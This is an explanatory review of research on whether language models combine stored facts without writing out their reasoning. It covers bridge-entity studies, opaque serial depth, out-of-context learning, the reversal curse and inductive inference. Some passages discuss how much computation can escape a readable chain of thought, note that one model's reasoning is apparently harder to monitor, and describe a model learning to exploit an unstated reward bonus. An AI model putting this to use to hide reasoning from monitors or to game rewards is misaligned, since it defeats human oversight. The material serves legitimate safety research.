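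The averages combine very different kinds of question. In the largest model, retrieval of the bridge passed 80% for 34 of the 52 kinds, but use of the bridge did so for only five. Use passed 80% in all three model sizes for questions about the president of the country with a given anthem. So a pathway through the bridge exists, but how much a model relies on it depends heavily on the subject. The flat trend also covers only one family of models, and later models improved a great deal on two-hop questions.

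The test of use could be wrong in either direction. Yang and colleagues may have missed some of the reasoning because they changed only one layer at a time and tracked only the first token of the name. A nudge can also have an effect that the model would never produce itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens when researchers change a state along a single direction. That direction may combine a part that tracks the concept but has no effect on later layers with an unrelated part that does affect the output. The answer then changes as the researchers hoped, even though the model was not using that direction to represent the concept. Replacing a whole state, as in the Eiffel Tower example, avoids this error.

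### Finding the bridge too late

Biran and colleagues suspected that many failures happen because a model identifies the bridge too late. They ran a question that a model had got wrong and saved one token's hidden state at a late layer. Then they ran the question again and put the saved state into the same token at an earlier layer, so that it passed through the layers in between a second time. This method, which they call back-patching, corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

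A failure counted as corrected if any choice of the two layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such choices, so some corrections could be luck. Luck probably wasn't the main cause, because models with more layers offer more choices, yet the best result came from a model with 32 layers and the worst from one with 40. The choices that worked also followed a pattern. At the final token of Llama 2 13B, they mostly moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones. The 66% is an upper limit, because reaching it would require knowing the right layers in advance, which nobody does. Biran and colleagues say that a chain of thought would be far more effective for anyone who only wants better answers.

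These results suggest that a network stores each fact at some depth and can retrieve it only there. Suppose a model can look up Lennon's wife only in layers 5 to 15. If it has identified Lennon by layer 9, and the name reaches the final token by layer 12, it can still find Ono. If it identifies him at layer 16, it has already passed the layers that hold the fact. The same model can complete "The spouse of John Lennon is" because the name is in the prompt and therefore available from the first layer.

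The explanation also fits Greenblatt's results on sums and elements. To name the element, Claude Opus 4.5 would have to look it up in layers after the addition. If it stores the periodic table mostly in earlier layers, the lookup comes too late.

But back-patching both lets the model use facts stored in the lower layers and gives it more layers of computation. A model might fail because it runs out of layers, even if the upper layers hold every fact it needs. Researchers can more easily separate the two causes in small models trained from scratch, where they control which facts the network has practised combining. Missing facts in the upper layers also can't explain why small transformers failed the birth-year test, because the facts they had to chain were already in the prompt.

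### When the bridge crowds out the answer

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) found a different problem in Llama 2 7B. They used questions with the relations in the opposite order, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the bridge is Mozart's mother, Maria, and the answer is Leopold. On 568 questions about people, they compared how highly the model ranked the answer, the bridge and the person found by applying only the last relation (Mozart's own spouse, Constanze). The answer ranked first in 52.3% of cases and the bridge in 42.4%, so the bridge accounted for nearly all the mistakes.

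Word order helps explain this. A token's state can't depend on later words, so the state at "mother" is the same in "Mozart's mother is" as in the longer question. In both, its upper layers are preparing to output "Maria". In the failures, the final token receives this information around layer 28 of 32. The last few layers start to look up Maria's spouse, which makes "Leopold" more likely, but "Maria" has become even more likely. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has already read "spouse" when it reaches "Imagine", so the bridge probably competes less with the correct answer.

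Yu and colleagues see this as partial support for Biran and colleagues, since the lookup does come late. But they also find that the upper layers hold usable knowledge about the second fact. If they are right, the model fails because it promotes the bridge more strongly than the answer. Fixing that might only require the model to stop promoting the bridge, whereas a model without the fact in its upper layers would need another copy of it there.

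Their fix, back attention, helps with either problem. It is a small added component that lets a lower layer use the upper layers' states from a first pass, after which the model runs again. They trained it on top of four open models and tested them on two-hop questions. Accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% for Mistral 7B. In the Mozart example, the component learned to send the upper-layer states at "mother" to layer 6 of the final token, much as the explanation based on layers would predict. Because the comparison is with the original models, some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the new connection. Accuracy also rose on arithmetic, which suggests that a second run through the layers is useful for more than retrieving facts.

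### Longer chains and the Dallas example

According to the layer-by-layer account, a model retrieves the facts in a chain one after another, in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* on chains of up to four facts, using Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. On two-hop questions, they found the expected order. In Llama 3, the bridge became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the order reversed, and the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6.

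They propose that the early layers call up many associated names at once, including some from further along the chain, and that attention in the deeper layers picks out the one that fits. On this account, a model that has learned both facts can still fail because the longer question doesn't call up the second fact strongly enough, or because the deeper layers don't pick it out. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers removed the models' knowledge of the first fact.

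An answer that is readable so early could also be a good guess. The last words of a question often narrow the possibilities, and if the question asks for a country or a language, the model may have likely candidates before it follows the chain. Liu and colleagues counted only questions for which the model knew every single fact, but that doesn't rule out guessing. Their other experiment also suggests guessing. Disturbing the early layers at the end of the question reduced the probability of the right answer much more in GPT-J, the weaker model, than in Llama 3. Weaker models seem to rely more on association. The two-hop results still support the layered account, but it would be risky to assume that a model answers a four-hop question in four ordered steps.

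*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the conclusions of such patching experiments can change with the measure used and the way the prompt is corrupted. It recommends replacing a word in the prompt with a similar one, whereas Liu and colleagues added random noise.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, gives the best-known example of a two-step answer in a commercial model. It traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features that each respond to a recognisable idea, then drew an attribution graph showing which features contribute to which others. In the graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" combines with a feature for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

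The researchers could also manipulate the "Texas" step, which is better evidence than reading it. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an account of the study, describes a similar intervention on the prompt "the opposite of small is". When the researchers replaced the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", the model answered "little". *ADAG* (2026) notes that another group found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, though in both cases people had to interpret the graphs by hand.

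This is good evidence that a model can compose facts through a bridge, but the question is easy. Texas is much like a country, and models handled country bridges well in the SOCRATES test. The facts are also among the best known in American geography. The graph doesn't show why models found it so much harder when the bridge was a year.

### How many silent steps a model has room for

When each step depends on the one before it, a model needs enough layers to do the steps in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read, such as a written chain of thought. If a task needs a longer sequence of dependent steps than this, the model can't do it without a readable step. The paper gives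 upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models and a tool that calculates them for other networks.

The measure depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count text as readable if it is made of tokens whose meaning the model learned in pretraining, even if later training has made the text hard to follow. A chain of thought that no person could understand therefore breaks up the computation just as a clear one does. The measure limits what a model does without writing, but not what it does in writing that no one can understand.

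Redwood Research, where they work, gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ *width* + log₂ *length* + 17)

Here *width* is the number of values in a hidden state and *length* is the number of tokens in the text, with both logarithms rounded up. The logarithms appear because each basic operation may combine only two numbers, so adding up 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds. In a model with 80 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps, so the depth is 6,560. Doubling the length of the text adds only 80 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Redwood puts every open model that reasons in ordinary text below 17,000 and says that depth has grown slowly in recent years.

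Each of these thousands of steps is a tiny operation, and looking up a fact takes a great many of them. In Llama 3 70B, Biran and colleagues could first read the bridge at layer 27 of 80 on average, so a third of the network had gone by before the second lookup could begin. Depth gives only an upper limit on silent reasoning, and a model's actual performance can be well below it. Greenblatt's filler numbers, for example, raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores while leaving its depth practically unchanged.

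This limits what we can learn about Astra from the measure. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being one reason Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but says the cause is unclear. A looped transformer that runs 60 layers twice has about the same depth as an ordinary one with 120 layers, so the measure doesn't capture any advantage the loop gives in retrieving a second fact.

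## Teaching a model two invented facts and asking for their consequence

Invented facts give the cleanest test of whether a large model can combine what it knows, because the model can't have memorised the answer. Researchers might fine-tune a model on one document stating that a man called Russ is married to someone called Hay, and on another stating that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They check that the model has learned each fact, then ask where Russ's spouse was born. If the model answers many such questions correctly, though no document states the answers, it must have combined facts stored in its weights. The method also works on large models that would be too expensive to train from scratch for an experiment.

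This method's weakness is that real facts appear in many documents throughout pretraining, while invented ones appear only in a batch of similar sentences at the end. The model may store the two kinds differently, and several experiments suggest that this matters a great deal.

### A chatbot that answers in German

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Taken out of context*. They invented seven chatbots, each with a task, such as answering in German (Pangolin) or giving a country's international calling code (Aardvark). They fine-tuned models on descriptions of the chatbots, but not on examples of their replies, and then asked how Pangolin would answer a question such as "What's the weather like today?" A model that could act on the description would reply in German.

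When the researchers trained GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description, it scored at most 6%, against 2% before fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic marking. When they had ChatGPT reword each description 300 times ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), GPT-3 scored 17%. They don't know why rewording helped so much. One possibility is that a model can fit 300 identical sentences by memorising the exact words, which works less well when the wording varies.

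The two-fact version of the test named only the chatbot's maker, as in "Latent's AI assistant". Some training documents stated that the company Latent had released Pangolin, and others that Pangolin answers in German, but none mentioned both Latent and German. The best score was 9%, from a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most test questions, and an English question rarely gets a German answer by accident. This is evidence that the models combined the two facts, but it comes from one task out of seven.

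The low averages are hard to interpret because a model might not recall the description, might not connect the company to the chatbot, or might be bad at the task. The smallest models learned to recite the descriptions as well as the largest ones did, but they were worse at acting on them. They were also worse at the tasks even with the instructions in the prompt.

Even a weak ability of this kind can have large effects if later training rewards it. Berglund and colleagues trained a LLaMA model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each reply and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The program gave up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 points for any reply in German, which the prompt did not mention. After 500 training steps, a copy that had been trained on documents about Pangolin's German replied in German 88% of the time. A copy trained without those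 documents never discovered the bonus. The first copy only had to try German occasionally for the reward to make German replies more frequent.

### Two invented facts learned apart

A cleaner test is to ask the model for a plain fact instead of a behaviour. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used 693 chains like the one about Russ, each made up of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

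For 450 of the chains, the training text contained the two single facts and the combined question, answered once with the steps written out and once without. These chains were meant to teach the models how to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, the text contained only the two single facts, and the researchers kept the combined questions for the test. They worded every question and answer in 30 ways, which gave 68,580 training examples.

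The four models learned the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the 243 combined questions when they could write out the steps, so they had learned the facts in a form they could reason with. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored no better than chance.

A model can score at chance and still lean slightly towards the right answers, so Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss in the two open models. The loss is lower the more probability a model gives to an answer. Throughout training, the loss on the correct cities was nearly identical to the loss on cities taken at random from other test questions, so practice on 450 chains had not moved the models even slightly towards the right answers on the rest.

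The researchers then tried two repairs on Llama. One addressed the explanation, from studies of model internals, that a model can't use the second fact if it stores it in earlier layers than the first. Balesni and colleagues point out that if this were the only problem, and the model stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy would be around 50%. That argument assumes that the model stores the two facts independently, which may not be true when it learns them in the same way. So they also forced the order. They taught the spouse facts to layers 0 to 12 with all other layers frozen, then the birthplaces to layers 12 to 24, and finally trained every layer on the combined questions. They ran the whole cycle twice. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the models worse at recalling single facts, which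 put this repair at a disadvantage.

The other repair trained the model to find the bridge. An extra training signal rewarded the hidden state at layer 10, on the last token of a description such as "Russ's spouse", for pointing to "Hay". This did not raise accuracy either. Llama learned to produce the right bridge for the training questions but not for new ones, so it had apparently memorised the bridges one by one. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that did find the bridge would use it. Balesni and colleagues also note that the signal rewarded only finding the bridge, and that rewarding its use would have been much harder to implement.

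### What brings the ability back

Latent answers rose above chance when the training text put both facts about a family in the same document. This is weak evidence of inference, because a model trained on a document that mentions Russ and later Showing can learn to associate the two directly and skip Hay. When the researchers put facts about three other families between the two sentences, accuracy fell. With ten other families, it dropped to chance, though the loss stayed a little better than chance.

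Llama also did better than chance when the researchers skipped fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, shuffled among the facts of ten other families, so it didn't have to retrieve either fact from its weights.

In the most informative experiment, Balesni and colleagues combined invented facts with real ones. They wrote 17 sets of about 20 facts each that tied fictional people to real things, such as a woman named Nadia Hassan-Virtanen whose favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts alone, then asked questions such as who created Nadia's favourite language or when it came out. The model had to know the fact about Scala from pretraining. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing out its reasoning.

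Guessing common answers can't explain this result, because the model gave the right answers more probability than it gave the same answers shuffled among the questions. Its training text also contained no combined questions, whereas the models in the wholly invented test had 450 chains to learn from and still failed. But 20% is low. If the model knew the second fact 65% of the time, it combined the two facts in roughly three out of ten of those cases, a compositionality gap of about 70%. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over 63 kinds of question that differed widely in difficulty.

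Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts if it learned one of them in pretraining. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the fact learned in pretraining always came second in the chain, after an invented one.

The researchers suggest that the problem comes from the bridge's two roles. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to output "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to take "Hay" as an input. The internal state that makes the model output a name may not let it look up facts about that name. A chain of thought avoids the mismatch because the model writes the name down and reads it back as input. This is a reasonable guess, but on its own it doesn't explain why the model could use Scala as a bridge and not Hay, and the researchers say they have no explanation for the difference.

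### How pretraining prepares a model for new facts

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) offer a likely explanation in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They also tested the invented fact in both positions, using OLMo, an open model with 7 billion weights. In one test, the new fact came first. The model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and it already knew which language people speak there. In the other, the new fact came second. The model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, and the researchers asked it to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

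Feng and colleagues ranked all the possible answers by the probability the model gave them and recorded the rank of the correct one, counting from 0. Before fine-tuning, the average rank was above 9. After fine-tuning on the facts alone, it was 0.00 when the new fact came first and 1.80 when it came second. The model can therefore use a new fact in either position, though a little less reliably in the second. The result depends on the training settings, and the model often combined the facts only at certain learning rates, which set how much the weights change at each step.

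To see where the model kept the new facts, the researchers replaced the weights of the original network with the fine-tuned weights, one component at a time. If the right answer became more likely, that component held the new information. When the new fact came first, this information was mostly in the early and middle layers, at the words "John Doe". When it came second, it was mostly in the late layers, at the end of the question.

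They then froze some layers during fine-tuning so that the model had to store the fact elsewhere. The table gives the average position of the right answer to the combined question, where lower is better.

| Frozen layers | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the top three rows, the model recalled the new fact perfectly. So a model can recall a fact perfectly and still be unable to use it in one of the two positions, depending on which layers store it. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to avoid this problem by storing a fact in many layers.

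Other parts of the network also have to fetch the stored fact and use it. Feng and colleagues call these parts extractive structures. When the question is about the language of John Doe's city, some parts identify John Doe, and others turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Fine-tuning hardly changes them, because the model already built them in pretraining. Feng and colleagues propose that the model builds them when it already knows a fact and reads a sentence stating one of its consequences. It can learn to predict that sentence by memorising it, or by learning to fetch the stored fact and infer the consequence. What it learns the second way also works for facts it meets later.

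If a model infers consequences by learning to fetch stored facts, the order of its training text should matter, because it can't learn to fetch a fact it hasn't yet been trained on. To test this, Feng and colleagues assigned a random animal to each city and made up two verbs, so that if Tokyo's animal was the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". One copy of the model read all the "dax" facts before the "wug" consequences, another read them in the opposite order, and a third read them mixed together. All three learned the training sentences. The researchers then taught each copy "dax" facts about new people and asked for the "wug" consequences. The copy that had read the consequences first did much worse than the other two, but still somewhat better than chance, which the researchers take as a sign of a further mechanism they have not identified.

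They also took the change in the weights from learning the consequences and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different pairings of people and cities. The average rank of the right animal, as determined by the new pairings, improved from 9.13 to 1.13. So the change held a general way of getting from a city to its animal, along with some memorised pairs of people and animals from the original training.

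This account fits what Balesni and colleagues found. Pretraining text contains many consequences of facts about Scala or Tokyo, so training has pushed the model to learn how to get from "Scala", once it has found it internally, to facts about Scala. Training has not done the same for Hay, who appears in one fact as a spouse and in another as someone born in Showing. Forcing the two facts into the right layers wouldn't help if nothing connects them. The 450 practice chains apparently taught connections only for their own bridges, and Balesni and colleagues concede that one combined question per bridge may not have been enough. The strongest model they tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, so their result is weak evidence about how a model like GPT-6 Astra would handle two invented facts.

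### Corrected facts that don't reach their consequences

A developer can correct one fact in a model by directly changing a small number of weights. Researchers call this knowledge editing, and they call the changes that should follow in related answers ripple effects. For example, if an edit changes John Doe's city from Tokyo to Paris, the model should also say that people in his city speak French.

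The results with frozen layers suggest how an edit can fail. If the edit changes only the last eight layers, the model will say that John Doe lives in Paris when asked, because those layers can produce the fact. But a question about the language of his city depends on the earlier layers, which still hold Tokyo, so the model may well answer "Japanese". If the edit changed only the early layers, the model might instead fail to use the new fact as the second step of a chain.

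Feng and colleagues therefore argue that it matters which layers an edit changes, and they recommend editing a fact at every layer. Some earlier researchers had concluded that the layer doesn't matter, because a model can state the edited fact whichever layer holds it. Feng and colleagues' evidence is indirect, since they taught a model new facts by ordinary fine-tuning and did not overwrite old ones.

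### Facts that work in only one direction

Some chains require a model to recall a fact in the opposite order from its training data. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models almost always fail at this. They invented celebrities such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences that always gave the description before the name. The largest GPT-3 then gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked questions such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences gave the name first, accuracy was 50.0% for questions that gave the name and 0.0% for questions that gave the description.

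When models trained on sentences that gave the name first were prompted with the description, they gave the right name no more probability than a random one. The researchers tried larger models, rewordings, a much larger training set, and extra celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, but none of these helped. This is likely because next-token prediction only teaches a model to predict later words from earlier ones. A sentence that begins with a description and ends with "Uriah Hawthorne" teaches the model to predict the name from the description, and nothing in the training teaches it to predict the description from the name.

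Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from invented facts because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in GPT-4's training text. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private people, but Llama models without such training showed the same imbalance.

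This also limits two-step answers. A model that learned "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" may be unable to use the fact in a question that starts from her. Balesni and colleagues wrote their same-document training text in the logical order for this reason.

More training text doesn't easily solve the problem, which persists even after trillions of tokens. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to Zipf's law, the tendency of a few words and names to appear very often and most to appear rarely. Famous facts turn up in both orders, but most facts don't. In the paper's experiments, models trained on text in both directions, with names kept intact, did far better on reversed questions.

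A model's training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, whose training objective differs from Llama's, scored about 80% on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%. The paper's fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. So the failure comes from how most language models learn, and other kinds of network can largely avoid it.

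Another exception arises when a fact is one of many related ones. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) built a world of 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones, and replaced the important words with nonsense. For example, they might train a model on the statement that "gruds" (dogs) are a type of "abmes" (mammals), then ask it which things abmes include. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, fine-tuned on this world, reversed facts more often than chance. The researchers suspect that other facts in the training text helped. A model that has read that eagles have wings may connect eagles with birds even if it never reverses "birds include eagles". It would then be succeeding more by association than by reversal. Real knowledge is full of such overlaps, so the reversal curse is probably milder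 for well-documented subjects than for a celebrity with one invented fact.

### The same facts in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues mainly wanted to compare fine-tuning on a set of facts with putting the same facts in the prompt. For the prompt version, they included the whole training set, or a large sample of it, and asked the same questions. They scored the model by the probability it assigned to each possible answer, so it could not benefit from writing out its reasoning.

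On questions about the invented celebrities from the reversal experiments, the model with the facts in its prompt was almost always right, while the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always preferred names it had seen as answers in training, regardless of the question. Its failure therefore came partly from a bias that fine-tuning introduced, as well as from a missing ability.

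Prompting also worked better than fine-tuning on syllogisms, such as inferring from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning still did better than chance, perhaps because sentences that begin with "all" can be chained by simple association, which does not work for most other kinds of syllogism. Prompting had a smaller advantage in the nonsense world of animals and objects. Neither method did well when the training text gave only one fact about a category, which was the larger category it belonged to. The model had to infer the rest from that fact.

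These results are the opposite of those from City 50337 and the similar tasks, where GPT-3.5 often did better after fine-tuning than with the documents in its prompt. Those tasks required the model to find a pattern across many examples, whereas Lampinen and colleagues asked for consequences of stated facts. Having the exact sentences in the prompt seems to help most when the model has to work out what follows from them.

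Lampinen and colleagues used the prompt's advantage to improve fine-tuning. They had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write down rewordings, reversals and other conclusions, which they added to the training text. A model fine-tuned on the larger set often did as well as one with the facts in its prompt, and sometimes better. This is a useful way to teach a model new information, but the model no longer has to infer most of the conclusions from its weights, because another model has written them into the training text.

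### When the consequence is false

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it more likely to state falsehoods. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination* that the same process produces both the valid and the invalid conclusions that models draw from such facts. They invented people and divided them into five groups. Everyone in a group shared one fact, such as living in Paris, and one supposed consequence, such as speaking French. They trained the models on the fact for everyone but on the consequence for only 20% of the people, then asked for the consequence for the rest. One version used real pairs of city and language, while the others used arbitrary pairs, so that living in a certain country might go with writing code in Java.

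The table shows the average position of the expected answer among ten candidates, counting from 0.

| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
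| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

With only a handful of people per group, all five models learned the true association almost perfectly, and most also learned several arbitrary ones. But the arbitrary results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Only five of the ten candidates are of the right kind (for example, five are languages and five are cities). A model that had learned only to name some language would rank the correct one at position 2 on average, counting from 0, so scores near 2 or above are little evidence that a model learned the association. Gemma learned the arbitrary language associations almost as well as the true ones, while Qwen seems not to have learned the arbitrary ones at all.

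Huang and colleagues explain the process with a very small, single-layer transformer. Its scores can be pictured as a table with a row for each person and a column for each answer. Alice's row has a 1 under "Paris" and a 1 under "French", because the training text states both. Bob's row also has a 1 under "Paris", but his score under "French" is an unknown number *x*. Many values of *x* fit the training text equally well, so the value the model learns depends on which solutions training tends to find.

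One natural measure of the size of such a table is the sum of its squared entries, here 3 + *x*². The smallest value comes at *x* = 0, so a network that kept this sum small would draw no conclusion about Bob. Another measure is the nuclear norm, which is small when a few patterns can account for the whole table. For this table its square is

3 + *x*² + 2|*x* − 1|

This equals 5 at *x* = 0 and reaches its minimum, 4, at *x* = 1. A network that keeps the nuclear norm small therefore gives Bob the same score for French as Alice. The two rows are then identical, so one pattern covers both.

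Huang and colleagues prove that the difference depends on whether training adjusts two matrices in an attention layer separately. These value and output matrices determine what information moves and how it affects the answer. When they are trained separately, as in real transformers, training tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Many theorists multiply them into one matrix before training for convenience, and training then tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Both versions can represent exactly the same answers. In a test with 80 people, both learned the training text perfectly, but only the version with two matrices inferred the missing consequences.

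They also derive how strongly the model prefers the expected answer. On the training examples, the right answer beats every wrong one by a margin of at least 1. For people whose consequence the model never read, the margin is at least √(*m*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ/*m*ₜₑₛₜ) or 1, whichever is smaller, where *m*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ is the number of people in each group with a stated consequence and *m*ₜₑₛₜ is the number without one. If one person in five has a stated consequence, the ratio is 1 to 4 and the margin is at least 0.5. The bound is above zero even if only one person has a stated consequence, which is consistent with how few examples the larger models needed. The derivation doesn't depend on whether living in Paris has anything to do with speaking French, so the same training would also make the model answer that Bob writes Java.

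The proof covers a one-layer model with simplified attention, so it can only suggest what happens in a model with 32 layers. The small network also does something simpler than chaining two facts. It learns that people who share one answer tend to share the other, which takes a single step and never involves going from Paris to French. This may be another reason the models failed in the Russ and Hay experiment, where no two people shared a spouse, so there was no group to generalise from.

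There are many such groups of real facts, and models evidently use some more than others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates active facts, from which a model can generalise, from inert facts, which it can recall but not generalise from in a given task. One test teaches a model to pair Paris with "crab" and checks whether it then pairs Munich with "crab" too. How well a model recalled the underlying facts predicted generalisation relatively poorly. A better predictor was whether a simple linear formula could read those facts from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning, and this held after the researchers controlled for recall, for how often the subject appears in text and for the size of the relation. A tester who checks only that a model can state both facts may therefore be counting some facts that the model could not have used.

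## Teaching a model scattered observations and asking for the pattern behind them

In the experiment with Russ and Hay, the training text stated both premises, and the model only had to connect them. In inductive out-of-context reasoning, no sentence states even part of the conclusion. For example, you can't tell whether a coin is biased from the record of one flip, but you can from the records of a thousand. The main evidence that models can find such patterns comes from *Connecting the Dots*, in which Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks of this kind.

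### Five tasks with a hidden value

Each of the five tasks starts from a hidden value *z*, such as the identity of a city. One procedure uses *z* to generate training documents *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ, and another uses *z* to generate test questions of a different form. The model sees the documents only in training, so to do well on the questions it must have worked out *z* from the documents. Answering the questions also requires knowledge from pretraining, such as what people eat in France.

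| Task | Hidden value | One training document | One test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | Which country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | A named coin lands heads 70% of the time | The coin landed heads | How likely is the coin to land heads? |
| Functions | A named function divides by 3 and rounds down | The function turns 19 into 6 | What does the function compute? |
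| Mixture of functions | The rule is either *x* − 1 or 3*x*, at random | −9 becomes −10 | Which rules does the task use? |
| Parity | Three named variables are 1, 0 and 0 | The sum of the three is odd | What is the value of the second variable? |

A correct answer may be a coincidence. A model asked to define an unknown function might sometimes answer "*x* + 14" regardless of what it has learned, because that is a plausible function. The untrained model is a poor comparison, since it often refuses to answer questions about a function it has not been trained on. The researchers therefore taught each model 19 functions at once and counted how often it answered "*x* + 14" when asked about the others. Suppose it gives that answer 30% of the time for the right function and 5% of the time for the rest. Only the difference counts as learning, because the 5% is how often the model gives that answer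 in general. On average, the models beat such baselines in all five tasks, though sometimes only slightly.

### Finding a city from its distances

A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney places City 50337 somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance, measured from another city, narrows the location to at most two points where the circles cross, and a third normally shows which one is right. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to the distances, rounded them to the nearest hundred and converted half of them to miles. This kept the model from matching them to distances it had memorised in pretraining.

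They replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with random five-digit numbers. For each hidden city, they chose 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, because distances to nearby cities would have made the task too easy. They asked for the distance and the compass direction, in five wordings each, which makes 500 × 2 × 5 = 5,000 documents per hidden city. Another 45 compared the hidden city with itself and with the other hidden cities, for a total of 5,045. They trained ten GPT-3.5 models, each with its own set of code numbers, for one pass through the documents.

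The models could predict distances to faraway cities that were missing from the training text with an average error of 283 km. When asked which city a number stood for, they named the right one 56% of the time, and they could also pick it out from a list of large cities in the same country. The options for the food question came from neighbouring countries, so a model had to choose boeuf bourguignon over beef Wellington and a Dutch cheese snack. The models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a guess among five options. This resembles the question about Nadia's favourite programming language, except that the model had to infer the first fact as well.

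Every training document and test question included an instruction stating that a GPS company had given ID numbers to real cities and that the assistant had access to the cities' names. The models therefore only had to work out which city each number stood for.

They were also worse at predicting distances under 2,000 km, including the distance from the hidden city to the real city it stood for. The training text had almost no short distances, so the models probably had trouble producing them. A model could identify City 50337 as Paris and still estimate its distance from Paris poorly, which suggests that what it had learned about the city did not affect all its answers.

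The models had trouble with less famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the training text included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell London from Paris, which are also about 350 km apart, so they were capable of the necessary precision. The researchers attributed the failure to a strong bias from pretraining towards well-known cities. Because of this bias, they used only large, popular cities in the main experiment, which means the 56% is a result for easy cases.

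### Why ordinary training can find a pattern

Fine-tuning trains the model only to predict the next token, not to identify a city or estimate a coin's bias. But a model that represents these hidden values makes better predictions. The coin task is the simplest example.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 times in 100 flips. A coin with a 70% bias would produce that exact sequence with probability 0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰, and a fair coin would produce it with probability 0.5¹⁰⁰. The ratio is

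(0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰) / 0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3,700

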